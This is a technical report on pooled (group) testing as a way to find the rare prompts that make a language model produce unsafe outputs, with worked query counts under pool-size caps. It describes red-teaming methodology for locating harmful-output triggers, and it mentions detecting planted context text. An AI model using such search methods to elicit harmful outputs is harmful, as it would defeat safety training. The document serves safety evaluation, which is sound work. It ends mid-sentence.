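# Pooled testing for finding the few prompts that trigger unsafe outputs, and what a cap on pool size does to it

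## What is being searched for, and why test prompts in groups?

Group testing, or pooled testing, is a method for finding a few unusual items in a large collection without testing each one separately. The tester combines several items, runs one test on the combination, and clears the whole group if the result is negative. Medical laboratories use it to look for infections, and drug researchers use it to look for active compounds. It could also be used to test the safety of language models, where the items are prompts and the unusual ones trigger unsafe outputs. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this, so the evidence comes from mathematics, laboratory work in other fields, and studies of how language models handle several items in one prompt.

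A tester has N candidate prompts and wants to know which ones make a particular language model, the target model, produce unsafe outputs. Each call to the target model is a query, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides whether the output is unsafe. A triggering prompt, or trigger, is a candidate that produces an unsafe output when sent to the target model on its own. K is the number of triggers, and the prevalence, p = K/N, is the share of candidates that are triggers.

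Candidate prompts are easy to generate. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) lists programs that fill in templates, mutate existing prompts, or have one language model write test cases for another. To decide whether a prompt succeeded, most of these programs use an automated judge or check for phrases typical of a refusal.

Triggers can be much rarer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five open models with safety training. Each model first generated one output per request by picking the most probable next word-piece at every step. A judge model scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. Four of the models gave harmful outputs for between 0.3% and 1.6% of the requests (one to five of the 313),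 and the smallest model did so for 16.6%.

Failures this rare still matter because people use these models so much. Angell and colleagues calculate that, at a million queries a day, a harmful output with a probability of one in a million occurs about once a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect behaviour that nobody saw during development to become prominent after release.

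Suppose that 5 of 1,000 candidate prompts trigger unsafe outputs (N = 1,000, K = 5), a prevalence of 0.5%. Testing the candidates one at a time takes 1,000 queries, and 995 of the outputs are safe. Each safe result was very likely beforehand, so the tester learns little from it. Pooling can clear many safe prompts with a single test.

### A list of triggers or an estimate of their share

Many safety evaluations report only a failure rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, records that when a harmful request came in a single message, the model answered badly a little more often than other recent Claude models. A rate is enough to compare two models, but a developer who wants to examine or fix particular failures needs a list of the prompts that caused them.

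Robert Dorfman's *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (1943), the paper that founded group testing, drew the same distinction for factory goods. Inspecting a sample is enough to decide whether to reject a whole lot for having too many defects, but not to weed out every defective unit. In the running example, a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 candidates contains no trigger about 59% of the time, and it always leaves the other 900 candidates unexamined.

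Testers can also use pools just to estimate the share of candidates that trigger unsafe outputs. If a tester divides the 1,000 candidates into 125 pools of eight and five pools test positive, the estimated share is 1 − (120/125)^(1/8), or about 0.51%. That is very close to the true share, but the tester still doesn't know which of the 40 candidates in the positive pools trigger unsafe outputs. *Group Testing*, a survey of the field's mathematics by Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), describes how biologists use this kind of calculation to estimate the proportion of insects that carry a disease. An approximate count takes far fewer tests than a full list, but this report is about finding the full list.

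### Dorfman's two-stage scheme

Dorfman wrote about the screening of American men called up for military service in the Second World War. The authorities analysed each man's blood separately for syphilis, and most of the results were negative. Dorfman proposed mixing the blood of, say, five men and analysing the mixture. If the result is negative, all five men are cleared with one analysis. If it is positive, the laboratory tests each of the five separately, using blood already drawn.

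With prompts, a pool is the set of candidates that the tester puts into one query, and the cap, c, is the largest number of candidates that one pool may hold. Assume that the tester fills every pool to the cap, and that each candidate is a trigger with probability p, independently of the others. The expected cost then follows in three steps:

1. A pool holds no trigger with probability (1 − p)^c, so it is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^c.
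2. Every pool costs one query, and a positive pool costs c more for the retests. The expected cost of a pool is 1 + c × [1 − (1 − p)^c].
3. Dividing by the c candidates in the pool gives the expected number of queries per candidate:

**1/c + 1 − (1 − p)^c**

The 1/c is each candidate's share of the pooled query, and it shrinks as pools grow. The rest is the chance that the candidate needs a retest, which rises because a larger pool is more likely to contain a trigger. For 1,000 candidates at p = 0.005, the two parts add up as follows.

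| Candidates per pool (c) | Pooled queries | Expected retests | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 25 | 225 |
| 8 | 125 | 39 | 164 |
| 15 | 67 | 72 | 139 |
| 50 | 20 | 222 | 242 |
| 100 | 10 | 394 | 404 |

Fifteen is the best pool size at this prevalence. When p is small, the formula is close to 1/c + pc, which is lowest near c = 1/√p, here about 14. Smaller pools already achieve most of the saving. Going from single prompts to pools of five removes 775 queries, while going from eight to fifteen removes only 25. A cap of eight therefore only slightly reduces the saving from this particular scheme.

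The formula treats the number of triggers as random, whereas the example fixes it at five, but for pools of five, eight and fifteen the two approaches give expected totals less than one query apart. Fixing K also limits the worst case. With pools of eight, the search takes at most 125 + 40 = 165 queries, which happens when the five triggers are in five different pools. If all five share a pool, it takes 133.

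The saving from pooling depends more on prevalence than on fine-tuning the pool size. In Dorfman's table, the best group size at 1% prevalence is 11, which cuts the number of tests by 80%. At 15%, the best size is three and the saving is 28%, and at 30% the saving is 1%. Aldridge and colleagues put the break-even point at about 30.7%, above which individual testing takes fewer tests than any version of the scheme. For the small model that failed on 16.6% of requests, pools of three would save only about a quarter of the queries.

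The closest laboratory parallel is high-throughput drug screening, which looks for the very few active compounds among many candidates. In *Design and Analysis Strategies for Pooling in High Throughput Screening*, Smucker, Brennan and colleagues (2026) put eight compounds into each small well of a plate, so that all eight share one reading. The number of compounds a well can hold has a fixed physical limit. *Large Row-Constrained Supersaturated Designs for High-throughput Screening* (Smucker, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives as possible reasons the size of the well, the minimum concentration a compound needs, and the ionic strength beyond which compounds may precipitate.

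### Pools fixed in advance, and prompts that cannot be told apart

Dorfman's scheme is adaptive, meaning the tester chooses later pools, including retests (pools of one), after seeing earlier results. In a non-adaptive scheme, the tester fixes all the pools before sending the first query. All the queries can then run at the same time, but there is no second round to resolve doubts, so each candidate has to go into several pools, in a combination no other candidate shares.

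A design matrix records the arrangement. It has one row per pool and one column per candidate, with a 1 where the pool contains the candidate and a 0 where it does not. Here is a small one, with four candidates, three pools and a cap of three:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pool 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pool 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose that exactly one of the four prompts is a trigger. If it is C, pools 1 and 3 are positive, and if it is D, pools 2 and 3 are positive. If pools 1 and 2 are positive, the trigger could be A or B. We can't tell which from the results, because A and B always appear together and so have identical columns. Repeating the same three pools would not help. Having a judge score the outputs on a scale would not help either if the effects of A and B add up, because the scores would depend only on their sum.

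A set of triggers is identifiable under a design if no other set would produce the same pattern of pool outcomes. When outcomes are graded, the effect sizes must be identifiable in the same way. In the small example, removing B from pool 2 repairs the design by making all four columns different from one another, so the tester can identify any single trigger.

The repaired design cannot always identify two triggers, because A with C, A with D, B with D, and C with D all make every pool positive. Whether the triggers can be identified therefore depends on how many there are as well as on the matrix. Aldridge and colleagues call a matrix K-separable if every possible set of K items gives a different pattern of outcomes. When pools behave perfectly, K triggers can be found without any risk of error exactly when the matrix is K-separable.

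The same reasoning explains why Dorfman needed a second stage. In the running example with a cap of eight, 125 pools hold each candidate once, so the eight members of a pool have identical columns. A non-adaptive design has to put candidates in more pools, and under a cap each extra appearance uses one of a pool's limited places. Let T be the total number of queries and a the number of pools in which each candidate appears. If all pools are full, then T × c = N × a, since both sides count the 1s in the matrix. Two appearances per candidate require 250 queries and three require 375, compared with an expected 164 for the adaptive scheme. The number of appearances needed depends on K and on the risk of error the tester accepts.

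### Three assumptions behind the savings

These figures depend on three things being true:

- Triggers are rare.
- A pool is positive if and only if it holds at least one trigger.
- A query costs about the same whatever its size.

There is decent evidence that triggers are rare among plain harmful requests to models with safety training, as long as the tester takes one output per request. That evidence weakens quickly as the tester takes more. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random outputs for each request, the share of requests with at least one harmful output rose from 0.3% to 17.9% in the most resistant model and from 16.6% to 99.5% in the least resistant. If a tester counts a candidate as a trigger after any harmful output in thousands of attempts, triggers may not be rare at all, and pooling may have no benefit. Candidates that a program has already tuned against the target model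 probably also contain a higher share of triggers than ordinary requests, though this is an inference.

The "if and only if" rule comes from blood testing, where it was a reasonable approximation. Dorfman noted that syphilis tests gave positive results even at great dilutions. Aldridge and colleagues still call the rule an idealisation, because enough negative blood could dilute the signal below what a test can detect. For prompts, the rule has no chemical basis, and a candidate may behave differently in a pool than alone.

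When the rule breaks, Dorfman's scheme protects against false alarms but not against misses. If a pool without triggers produces an unsafe output, the tester wastes c retests but then clears every member, because the scheme names a trigger only after testing that candidate alone. If a pool with a trigger produces a safe output, the tester discards the whole pool and never tests that trigger again.

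Dorfman required that testing a group be easier or cheaper than testing its members separately. Laboratory analysis easily meets this condition because a mixture of five samples goes through the same procedure as a single sample. But a pool of eight prompts is longer than a single prompt and may produce eight answers for the judge to read. So although pooling cuts calls to the target model from 1,000 to 164, it could save proportionally much less money.

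## What can be pooled, and what does one query then reveal?

A laboratory that mixes five blood samples gets one reading, but a language model that receives five prompts in one query can answer each separately, in which case the tester may not have to work out which prompt caused an unsafe output. Testers can combine candidate prompts in four ways, which differ in what the tester observes and what pooling saves.

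### Several questions, each with its own answer

In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed putting several questions into one call to save time and money. Users of language models often sent the same worked examples with every question to show the model how to answer. Cheng and colleagues sent the examples once per batch, followed by several numbered questions, and the model wrote a numbered answer to each. The numbers help the model keep its answers in order and let a program separate them. With b questions in each batch, N questions take N/b calls.

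Most of the saving comes from sending the text that questions share only once. Cheng and colleagues used 12 worked examples in each prompt. If each example is as long as a question plus its answer, a question sent alone takes 13 units of text, while six sent together take 18, or three each. In their tests, batches of six cut the cost by up to a factor of five. A safety tester has less to gain, because candidate prompts usually share little more than fixed instructions, and the model still has to write every answer.

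Batch prompting does reduce the number of queries, though. With 1,000 candidates and a cap of eight, 125 queries return 1,000 answers. Each answer carries the number of its prompt, so batch prompting needs no retests, unlike Dorfman's scheme. The number of queries also doesn't depend on how rare the triggers are. At a prevalence of 30%, where Dorfman's scheme saves almost no queries, batch prompting still takes 125.

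All this assumes that the items do not influence one another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call this assumption separability. It means that an item's result does not depend on which other items share the prompt, their order, or the item's own position. The usual design of a language model does not enforce this. When the model writes its twelfth answer in a batch of 25, its context already contains the other 24 items and its eleven earlier answers. Xie and Alanwar found that results often change with the batch. A model might also refuse a whole batch of eight prompts in one sentence, which leaves the tester with a single outcome for all of them.

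### Several fragments, one response

Candidates can be phrases, sentences or documents instead of complete requests. The tester places a pool of them around one fixed request, and the model writes one response to the whole prompt. Here a trigger is a candidate that draws an unsafe output when it is the only one in the prompt. This is group testing in the strict sense, because the tester sees one outcome per pool and the response may not show which candidate was responsible.

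Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, used this arrangement to find out which parts of a context led a model to make a particular statement. Their method has three steps:

1. Delete a random selection of the sentences in the context, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Calculate how probable the original response is, given the sentences that remain. Repeat this with other random selections.
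3. Fit a model in which each sentence adds a fixed amount to the outcome, with a penalty that sets most of these amounts to zero.

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the method used 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences, whereas deleting the sentences one at a time would have taken 98. They also used it to detect text that an attacker had planted in the context to control the response, which is close to a search for triggers. But the method starts from an existing response and needs the model's output probabilities. A tester still looking for an unsafe response would usually have to generate a new response for each pool and have it judged.

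Complete prompts can also produce a single outcome per pool, if the judge reads all the answers in a batch and gives one verdict on whether any is unsafe. This discards the information in the numbering, so it makes sense only if judging the batch as a whole takes much less work than judging each answer.

### Prompts sent singly, outputs judged together

A tester can instead send every candidate to the target model alone, store the outputs, and show the judge several at a time. The target model still receives 1,000 queries, but the judge needs fewer calls. Xie and Alanwar studied this kind of batched judging with social-media comments, short student answers and reviews. They gave a language model 25 items in one prompt and asked for a verdict on each. At that rate, 1,000 outputs take 40 calls to the judge. They report that AI vendors recommend such batches for moderation that doesn't have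 to happen in real time.

If the judge gives one verdict per bundle of outputs, Dorfman's arithmetic applies to the judging. When 0.5% of outputs are unsafe, judging 1,000 outputs in bundles of eight takes an expected 164 verdicts, including individual retests of the outputs in flagged bundles. The retests use stored outputs, so they add no queries to the target model.

The main advantage of pooling outputs is that the target model answers each prompt separately, so other prompts cannot hide a trigger or make a safe prompt look unsafe. Any errors from grouping occur when the judge reviews several outputs together, and the tester can correct them by showing the judge a single output. This method probably suits testers whose largest expense is human review.

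### Inputs merged inside the network

The last option is to merge the inputs themselves. Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, did this in image moderation to find rare inappropriate images. Their simplest version averages the pixels of several images and tests the blend. In another version, the network processes each image separately in its first layers, combines the resulting features, and runs the remaining layers once for the whole group. If the separate part accounts for a fifth of the computation and a group holds eight images, each image takes 0.2 + 0.8/8, or 30%, of the usual computation, before any retests. The output is one yes/no answer for the group.

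In *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, Ghosh, Saxena and Rajwade (2023) trained a similar network to count the objectionable images in a group. In *RevMUX*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2024) merged inputs inside language models. They trained small added components to combine the inputs partway through the model and separate the results at the end, so each input gets its own label. Merging can therefore produce one result for the group or one for each member.

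This approach has a serious drawback for finding triggers because it requires access to the inside of the model and some extra training, and the altered model may not fail on the same prompts as the original. Xu and colleagues also tested it only on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and not on open-ended answers. Merging therefore looks more promising for a judge, whose job is classification, than for the target model.

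### Yes/no, count and score outcomes

The outcome of a pooled test can reveal more or less about the candidates in the pool, depending on the kind of test. *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett, 2026) describes several kinds. The standard test gives a yes or no for whether the pool contains any unusual items, and a quantitative test gives their exact number. Between these are tests that give only a range for the number, and threshold tests that turn positive once the pool holds at least a set number of unusual items, such as two. An outcome can also be a numerical score, such as a judge's rating of how harmful a response is.

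The four-prompt design from the previous section, in its repaired form, shows the difference. Pool 1 holds A, B and C, pool 2 holds A and D, and pool 3 holds C and D. If exactly two of the prompts are triggers, the three pools give these results:

| Triggers | Yes/no outcomes | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes, yes, no | 2, 1, 0 |
| A and C | yes, yes, yes | 2, 1, 1 |
| A and D | yes, yes, yes | 1, 2, 1 |
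| B and C | yes, no, yes | 2, 0, 1 |
| B and D | yes, yes, yes | 1, 1, 1 |
| C and D | yes, yes, yes | 1, 1, 2 |

Each pair of triggers gives a different pattern of counts, including the four pairs that yes/no outcomes cannot tell apart. Counts still identify the triggers if the tester doesn't know how many there are. The 16 possible sets, from no triggers to all four, produce 16 different patterns of counts but only six patterns of yes/no outcomes. No choice of three pools would let yes/no outcomes distinguish all 16 sets, because three yes/no outcomes can form at most eight patterns. Yes/no testing would need a fourth query, and four queries are enough to test each prompt alone.

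Mathematicians know the count version as the puzzle of finding counterfeit coins with a spring scale. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) lists the minimum number of weighings for small collections, found by exhaustive search, including three weighings for four coins. The advantage over weighing coins one at a time grows with the number of coins. *On the Metric Dimension of Cartesian Products of Graphs*, by Cáceres, Hernando and colleagues, describes a scheme by Bernt Lindström in which 2^k − 1 weighings are enough for k × 2^(k−1) coins. Seven weighings are therefore enough for 12 coins, and 15 for 32, however many are counterfeit. For large n, the minimum for n coins is close to 2n/log₂ n.

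Scores can reveal more still, because triggers may differ in strength. Grampurohit, Mulleti and Rajwade (2025), in *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing*, write the count model as

**y = Ax**

Here A is the design matrix, y lists the pool outcomes, and x has a 1 for each trigger and a 0 for every other candidate. When the outcomes are scores, each entry of x is the effect of one candidate and can be any number. If the three pools score 0.5, 1.25 and 0.75, and at most two of the four prompts have any effect, the only solution is that prompt A adds 0.5 and prompt D adds 0.75. With yes/no outcomes, all three pools would just be positive.

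The tester now has to find the size of each effect as well as its source. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 could mean that A and C each add 1, or that B adds 2 and D adds 1. If the scores were counts, the second explanation would be impossible, because each prompt could add at most 1. Karimi, Kazemi and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple and Efficient Strategy for the Coin Weighing Problem*, studied coins whose weights can be any whole number up to a known limit. Nobody had yet found the best strategy, even for a collection with a total weight of two units.

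The equation also assumes that effects add up, but effects measured by a judge's ratings may not. On the 0 to 1 scale that Angell and colleagues used, two triggers that each score 0.75 alone cannot score 1.5 together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. Before fitting their model, they converted each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.

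Li, Sangwan and colleagues (2026), in *The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem*, note that counting the positives in each pool can greatly reduce the number of tests. But that advantage depends partly on large pools. Grampurohit and colleagues put each item into each pool with a probability of one half, which would mean about 500 prompts per query in the running example. With a cap of eight prompts and a prevalence of 0.5%, fewer than 2% of the pools that contain a trigger contain more than one. The count is therefore nearly always zero or one, and adds almost no information to a yes/no result. A judge who can count the unsafe answers in a response can also usually identify them, which gives the tester one outcome per prompt.

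Identifiability therefore depends on the pool design only when one outcome covers several prompts. If each prompt gets its own answer and separability holds, prompts that always appear in the same pools, and so have identical columns in the design matrix, can still be told apart. If separability fails, each answer depends partly on the other prompts in the pool, so it matters again which prompts are pooled together.

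### What limits the size of a pool

For prompts, the firmest limit is the context window, the largest amount of text that a model can handle at once. Most other limits are gradual, so the tester has to decide where to set the cap. What matters most depends on how the tester combines the candidates:

- In batch prompting, all the questions and all the answers have to fit into one exchange. Output length is likely to be the tighter limit when prompts call for long answers, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the method may not suit tasks such as story writing. Accuracy also tended to fall in their tests as batches grew, especially with long inputs.
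- With several fragments and one response, the output does not grow with the pool, so context length sets the outer limit. A trigger may lose its effect well before that, since, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out, models often struggle to use individual pieces of information in a long context.
- When the judge reads outputs in groups, the limit is the judge's attention. A person may start to skim, and a model's verdict on one output may shift with the others. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt.
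- When the network merges its inputs, the limit is how much its internal representation can hold. Xu and colleagues compress each of N inputs to 1/N of the usual width before joining them, so every extra input leaves less room for the rest. Liang and Zou tested groups of up to 16 images.

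## How many queries does pooling need, and how many more under a cap?

Dorfman's scheme, at its best pool size, takes about 139 queries to find 5 triggers among 1,000 candidates. Better schemes need only about 50, but their pools hold more than a hundred prompts. With a cap of eight prompts per pool, every scheme needs about 125 queries or more.

These figures assume yes/no outcomes that are always right. Later sections deal with numerical outcomes and with errors.

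### The counting bound

A run of T yes/no outcomes can form at most 2^T patterns. To identify the triggers with certainty, the tester needs a different pattern for every possible set of triggers, and there are C(N, K) ways to choose K triggers from N candidates. So 2^T must be at least C(N, K), which means

**T ≥ log₂ C(N, K)**

Five triggers among 1,000 candidates can form about 8.25 trillion possible sets. Forty-two outcomes can form only 4.4 trillion patterns, while 43 can form 8.8 trillion, so the tester needs at least 43 queries. This limit also applies to adaptive schemes, in which earlier outcomes determine each new pool, because a search with T queries still ends in one of at most 2^T sequences of outcomes.

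Accepting some risk of error barely reduces the number of queries needed. Aldridge and colleagues give the highest possible chance of success as 2^T / C(N, K), so each query below the bound halves that maximum. It is 53% with 42 queries and 13% with 40.

For rare triggers, the bound grows roughly in proportion to K but only slowly with N. Finding 5 triggers among a million candidates takes at least 93 queries, just over twice the minimum for a thousand candidates. A cap on pool size removes this slow growth, which is the main advantage of group testing.

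### Splitting positive pools in half

Adaptive schemes can come close to the counting bound with a method called binary splitting. Suppose that candidate 6 is the only trigger among eight candidates, numbered 1 to 8:

1. The tester queries all eight together. The pool is positive.
2. The tester queries 1 to 4. The pool is negative, so the trigger must be among 5 to 8, and that half needs no query of its own.
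3. The tester queries 5 and 6. The pool is positive.
4. The tester queries 5 alone. It is negative, so the trigger is 6.

One query shows that a set of n candidates contains a trigger, and log₂ n more (rounded up) find one. The tester then removes that trigger and repeats the search on the rest until a query on all the remaining candidates is negative. For 1,000 candidates, this takes 11 queries per trigger and one final check, or 56 in all when K = 5. The tester doesn't need to know K beforehand.

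Some of those queries provide almost no information, because while several triggers remain, a pool of all the candidates is certain to be positive and a pool of half of them very probably is. It is better to divide the candidates into K subsets, here five subsets of 200 candidates each, and search each one separately. Finding each trigger then takes nine queries, and each subset needs one final check, so the search takes at most 5 × 9 + 5 = 50 queries. *Small-Error Cascaded Group Testing* (McMorrow, Karamchandani and Jaggi, 2026) gives the number of queries for a more refined version, due to Hwang, as the counting bound plus K, which is about 48 here.

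The drawback is that the tester has to wait for results between queries. The tester can search the five subsets at the same time, but within a subset each query depends on the result of the previous one.

### Working out the triggers from fixed pools

Fixed pools avoid the wait, but the work of finding the triggers moves to the analysis. Two simple procedures do most of this work in the literature. Their names are COMP (combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit) and DD (definite defectives). Aldridge and colleagues illustrate both with a design of five pools and seven items, here labelled A to G:

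| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| Pool 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| Pool 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| Pool 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| Pool 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |

COMP clears every candidate that appears in a negative pool and labels the rest as triggers. Pool 1 clears A, C and F, and pool 3 clears A and E, so COMP labels B, D and G as triggers.

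DD starts the same way but treats B, D and G only as suspects. It then looks for positive pools that contain a single suspect. The only suspect in pool 4 is B, so B must be a trigger. The only suspect in pool 5 is D, so D must be one too. DD labels everything else safe, including G.

The outcomes don't show whether G is a trigger, because it appears only in pool 2, which B and D would make positive anyway. COMP labels such prompts as triggers, so the only errors it can make are false positives, while DD labels them as safe and can only miss triggers. For a safety tester, COMP's errors are easier to fix, because querying each flagged prompt once on its own removes the false positives.

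A third procedure, SCOMP, starts from DD's list and checks whether every positive pool contains a prompt on that list. If some do not, SCOMP adds the suspect that appears in the largest number of those pools, and repeats this until every positive pool contains a listed prompt. In the example, pools 2, 4 and 5 each contain B or D, so SCOMP gives the same answer as DD.

### The best pool size without a cap

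A yes/no outcome is most informative when both answers are equally likely. The tester should therefore aim for pools that are positive about half the time, a rule that Wang, Gabrys and Guruswami (2024), in *Quickly-Decodable Group Testing with Fewer Tests*, derive from the counting bound. If a pool holds m candidates, it contains no trigger with probability of about (1 − K/N)^m, which is close to e^(−Km/N). Setting this equal to one half gives

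**m = N ln 2 / K**

In the running example, the pool size m is about 139, which is coincidentally also the number of queries Dorfman's scheme needs. With exactly five triggers, a pool of this size is positive about 53% of the time, which is close enough to half.

Under COMP, a safe candidate remains a false suspect if every pool it appears in is positive. Each appearance has a nearly even chance of clearing it, so each extra appearance roughly halves the number of false suspects. If every candidate appears in ten pools, one or two of the 995 safe candidates remain false suspects, and with seventeen pools the average falls to about 0.02. In pools of 139, ten appearances per candidate take 72 queries and seventeen take about 122.

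The general formula for COMP is K ln N / (ln 2)², which also gives 72. DD can use fewer queries because it doesn't have to clear every safe candidate. It works as long as each trigger is the only suspect in at least one pool, which a few false suspects rarely prevent. When K is below √N, its formula is K ln(N/K) / (ln 2)², which gives about 55 queries here. Both formulas describe how the number of queries scales as N grows, so for 1,000 candidates they estimate the number needed but don't guarantee it.

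A second round lowers the total without a long chain of queries. Aldridge and colleagues analyse schemes that test pools first and then test each remaining suspect alone. By their formula, placing each prompt in seven pools of 139 takes about 50 queries and leaves the five triggers and about eight false suspects. Testing these individually brings the total to about 63 queries, slightly more than the 50 needed for binary splitting.

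The best pool size depends on K, the number of triggers, which the tester usually has to guess. A poor guess adds relatively few queries. For COMP with randomly filled pools, the analysis by Aldridge and colleagues implies that a tester who assumes half the true K needs about 36% more queries than one who knows it, and a tester who assumes twice the true K needs about 21% more.

### When testing one at a time is best

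Pooling loses its advantage when triggers are common. Peter Ungar showed that the cutoff for adaptive schemes is a prevalence of (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%, above which none uses fewer queries on average than testing each candidate alone. The cutoff is slightly lower if the tester knows the number of triggers, K, and wants a worst-case guarantee. Aldridge and colleagues report a proof that pooling cannot help in that case above 36.9%, and a conjecture that the true cutoff is one third.

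Matthew Aldridge proved a limit for pools fixed in advance. At any constant prevalence, however low, a design with fewer than N queries has a chance of error that stays above some positive level as N grows. This happens because, in a large enough collection, some candidate will share each of its pools with a trigger. All its pools are then positive whether or not it is a trigger itself, so the tester can only guess.

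The theorem applies to very large collections, though, and how large depends heavily on the prevalence. At 0.5%, COMP's formula exceeds N only when there are more than 10^41 candidates, so the limit has no practical effect in the running example. At 16.6%, the failure rate of the least resistant model in the study by Angell and colleagues, it already exceeds N with fewer than 20 candidates. For the 313 requests in that study, the formulas give over 600 queries for COMP and over 400 for DD. A fixed pooling design would be pointless there, though an adaptive scheme could still save some queries.

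### What a cap does to adaptive search

The outcomes contain no information about a candidate that was in none of the pools. To find every trigger with certainty, the tester therefore has to include every candidate at least once. (A tester who knows K exactly could leave out one candidate and settle its status by elimination.) T queries have room for at most T × c candidates, so

**T ≥ N/c**

With a cap of eight, testing all 1,000 candidates takes 125 queries, almost three times the counting bound. Stopping after 100 queries leaves at least 200 candidates untested, and the chance that they include at least one of the five triggers is about 67%.

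Adaptive schemes can get close to this minimum. The tester divides the candidates into N/c full pools, queries each one, and applies binary splitting to the positive pools. Finding a trigger in a pool of c takes log₂ c more queries. Leaving out a few extra checks, whose number is proportional to K, the total is

**N/c + K log₂ c**

| Cap (c) | First pass (N/c) | Splitting (K log₂ c) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
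| 4 | 250 | 10 | 260 |
| 8 | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| 16 | 63 | 20 | 83 |
| 64 | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| 139 | 7 | 36 | 43 |

With a cap of eight, the extra checks add at most five queries, for a worst-case total of 145. Dorfman's scheme takes an expected 164 queries with the same cap. Clever splitting saves only about 20 queries because both schemes use most of their queries on the same first pass.

The formula reaches its minimum at c = N ln 2 / K, the same best pool size as before. With larger pools, queries would again be almost always positive. As the cap drops below that size, the number of queries rises slowly at first and then steeply. In an adaptive search for five triggers among a thousand prompts, lowering the cap from 139 to 64 adds only three queries. A cap of 8 triples the number of queries needed without a cap, and lowering it to 4 adds another 120.

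*Sparsity-Constrained Community-Based Group Testing* (Jain, Cardone and Mohajer, 2024) says that the number of tests grows as the larger of N/c and K log N, where N is the number of prompts, K the number of triggers and c the cap on pool size. When N/c is larger, the cap determines how many queries are needed, and having fewer triggers hardly reduces that number. With 1,000 prompts and a cap of eight, finding a single trigger would still take at least 125 queries.

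### What a cap does to fixed pools

With full pools and a appearances per candidate, the relation T × c = N × a gives

**T = aN/c**

Testing each candidate alone takes N queries, so a fixed design saves queries only if c is larger than a. The saving therefore depends on how many appearances each candidate needs.

If every candidate appears in K + 1 pools and no two candidates share more than one pool, COMP identifies the K triggers without error, whichever candidates they are. A safe candidate shares at most one pool with each trigger, so the triggers can make at most K of its K + 1 pools positive. At least one of its pools is therefore negative, and COMP clears it.

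For five triggers and a cap of eight, this means six appearances and 750 queries. Such a design is easy to build:

1. Write the 1,000 candidates in a grid of 8 rows and 125 columns. Each column is a pool, which gives the first 125 pools.
2. Shift the second row by one place, the third by two places, and so on, with candidates that fall off one end returning at the other. The new columns are the next 125 pools.
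3. Shift every row again by the same amounts and read off the columns, until there are six sets of pools.

Two candidates in the same row never share a pool. Two candidates in different rows move relative to each other by one to seven places at each step. Over five steps they move at most 35 places, which is too few to go all the way round the 125 columns and meet again, so they share at most one pool.

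COMP cannot give the same certainty with fewer appearances per candidate. If a candidate is in only K pools, and each also holds another candidate, K triggers could be placed so that all of those pools test positive. With a cap of eight, certainty therefore takes a quarter fewer queries than testing every prompt alone. With a cap of four, it takes 1,500 queries, which is more than testing every prompt alone.

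Raising the cap reduces the number of queries needed to identify the triggering prompts with certainty, up to a point. Aldridge and colleagues describe a construction by Kautz and Singleton that builds pools from error-correcting codes. With suitable settings, it places up to 1,024 candidates in 192 pools of 32, so that each candidate appears in six pools and no two share more than one. Pools much larger than √N, about 32 here, would force some pairs to share two pools.

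The tester can save many more queries by giving up certainty. The K + 1 rule protects against the worst possible placement of triggers, but randomly placed triggers rarely end up in every pool that contains a given safe candidate. With a cap of eight, a safe candidate shares each pool with seven others, and there is about a 3.5% chance that at least one of them is a trigger. If the candidate is in two pools, it looks like a trigger only when both pools contain one. The averages for five randomly placed triggers are as follows.

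| Appearances (a) | Queries (T) | Average number of false suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 34 |
| 2 | 250 | about 1 |
| 3 | 375 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 750 | 0, guaranteed |

These figures also assume that no two candidates share more than one pool. Putting each candidate in two pools reduces the list to the five triggers and about one false suspect. Testing those six individually brings the total to about 256 queries. If the tester can run a second round anyway, Dorfman's scheme, which puts each candidate in only one pool, takes fewer queries. Using two pools per candidate is worthwhile when delay is a problem or when the tester wants nearly all the information from one round.

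Random placement is an assumption that may not hold. If a tester numbers the candidates in the order a program generated them, similar prompts may end up next to one another. The triggers will then cluster if similar prompts tend to fail together. Shuffling the candidates before filling the grid removes this problem.

### Theorems on capped pools

*Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing* (Gandikota and colleagues, 2017) shows that when pools are fixed in advance and a small chance of error is allowed, even a mild cap can change the number of tests needed from logarithmic in N to polynomial in N. In the running example, raising N from a thousand to a million while keeping five triggers increases the counting bound from 43 tests to 93. With a cap of eight, the minimum rises from 125 to 125,000.

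Their theorems let the number of triggers grow like N^θ, with θ below 1, and the cap grow like (N/K)^β, with β from 0 up to but not including 1. A β of zero means a constant cap, and a β near 1 means a cap close to the best unrestricted pool size. For very small error, they proved that any fixed design needs about

**1/(1 − β) × N/c**

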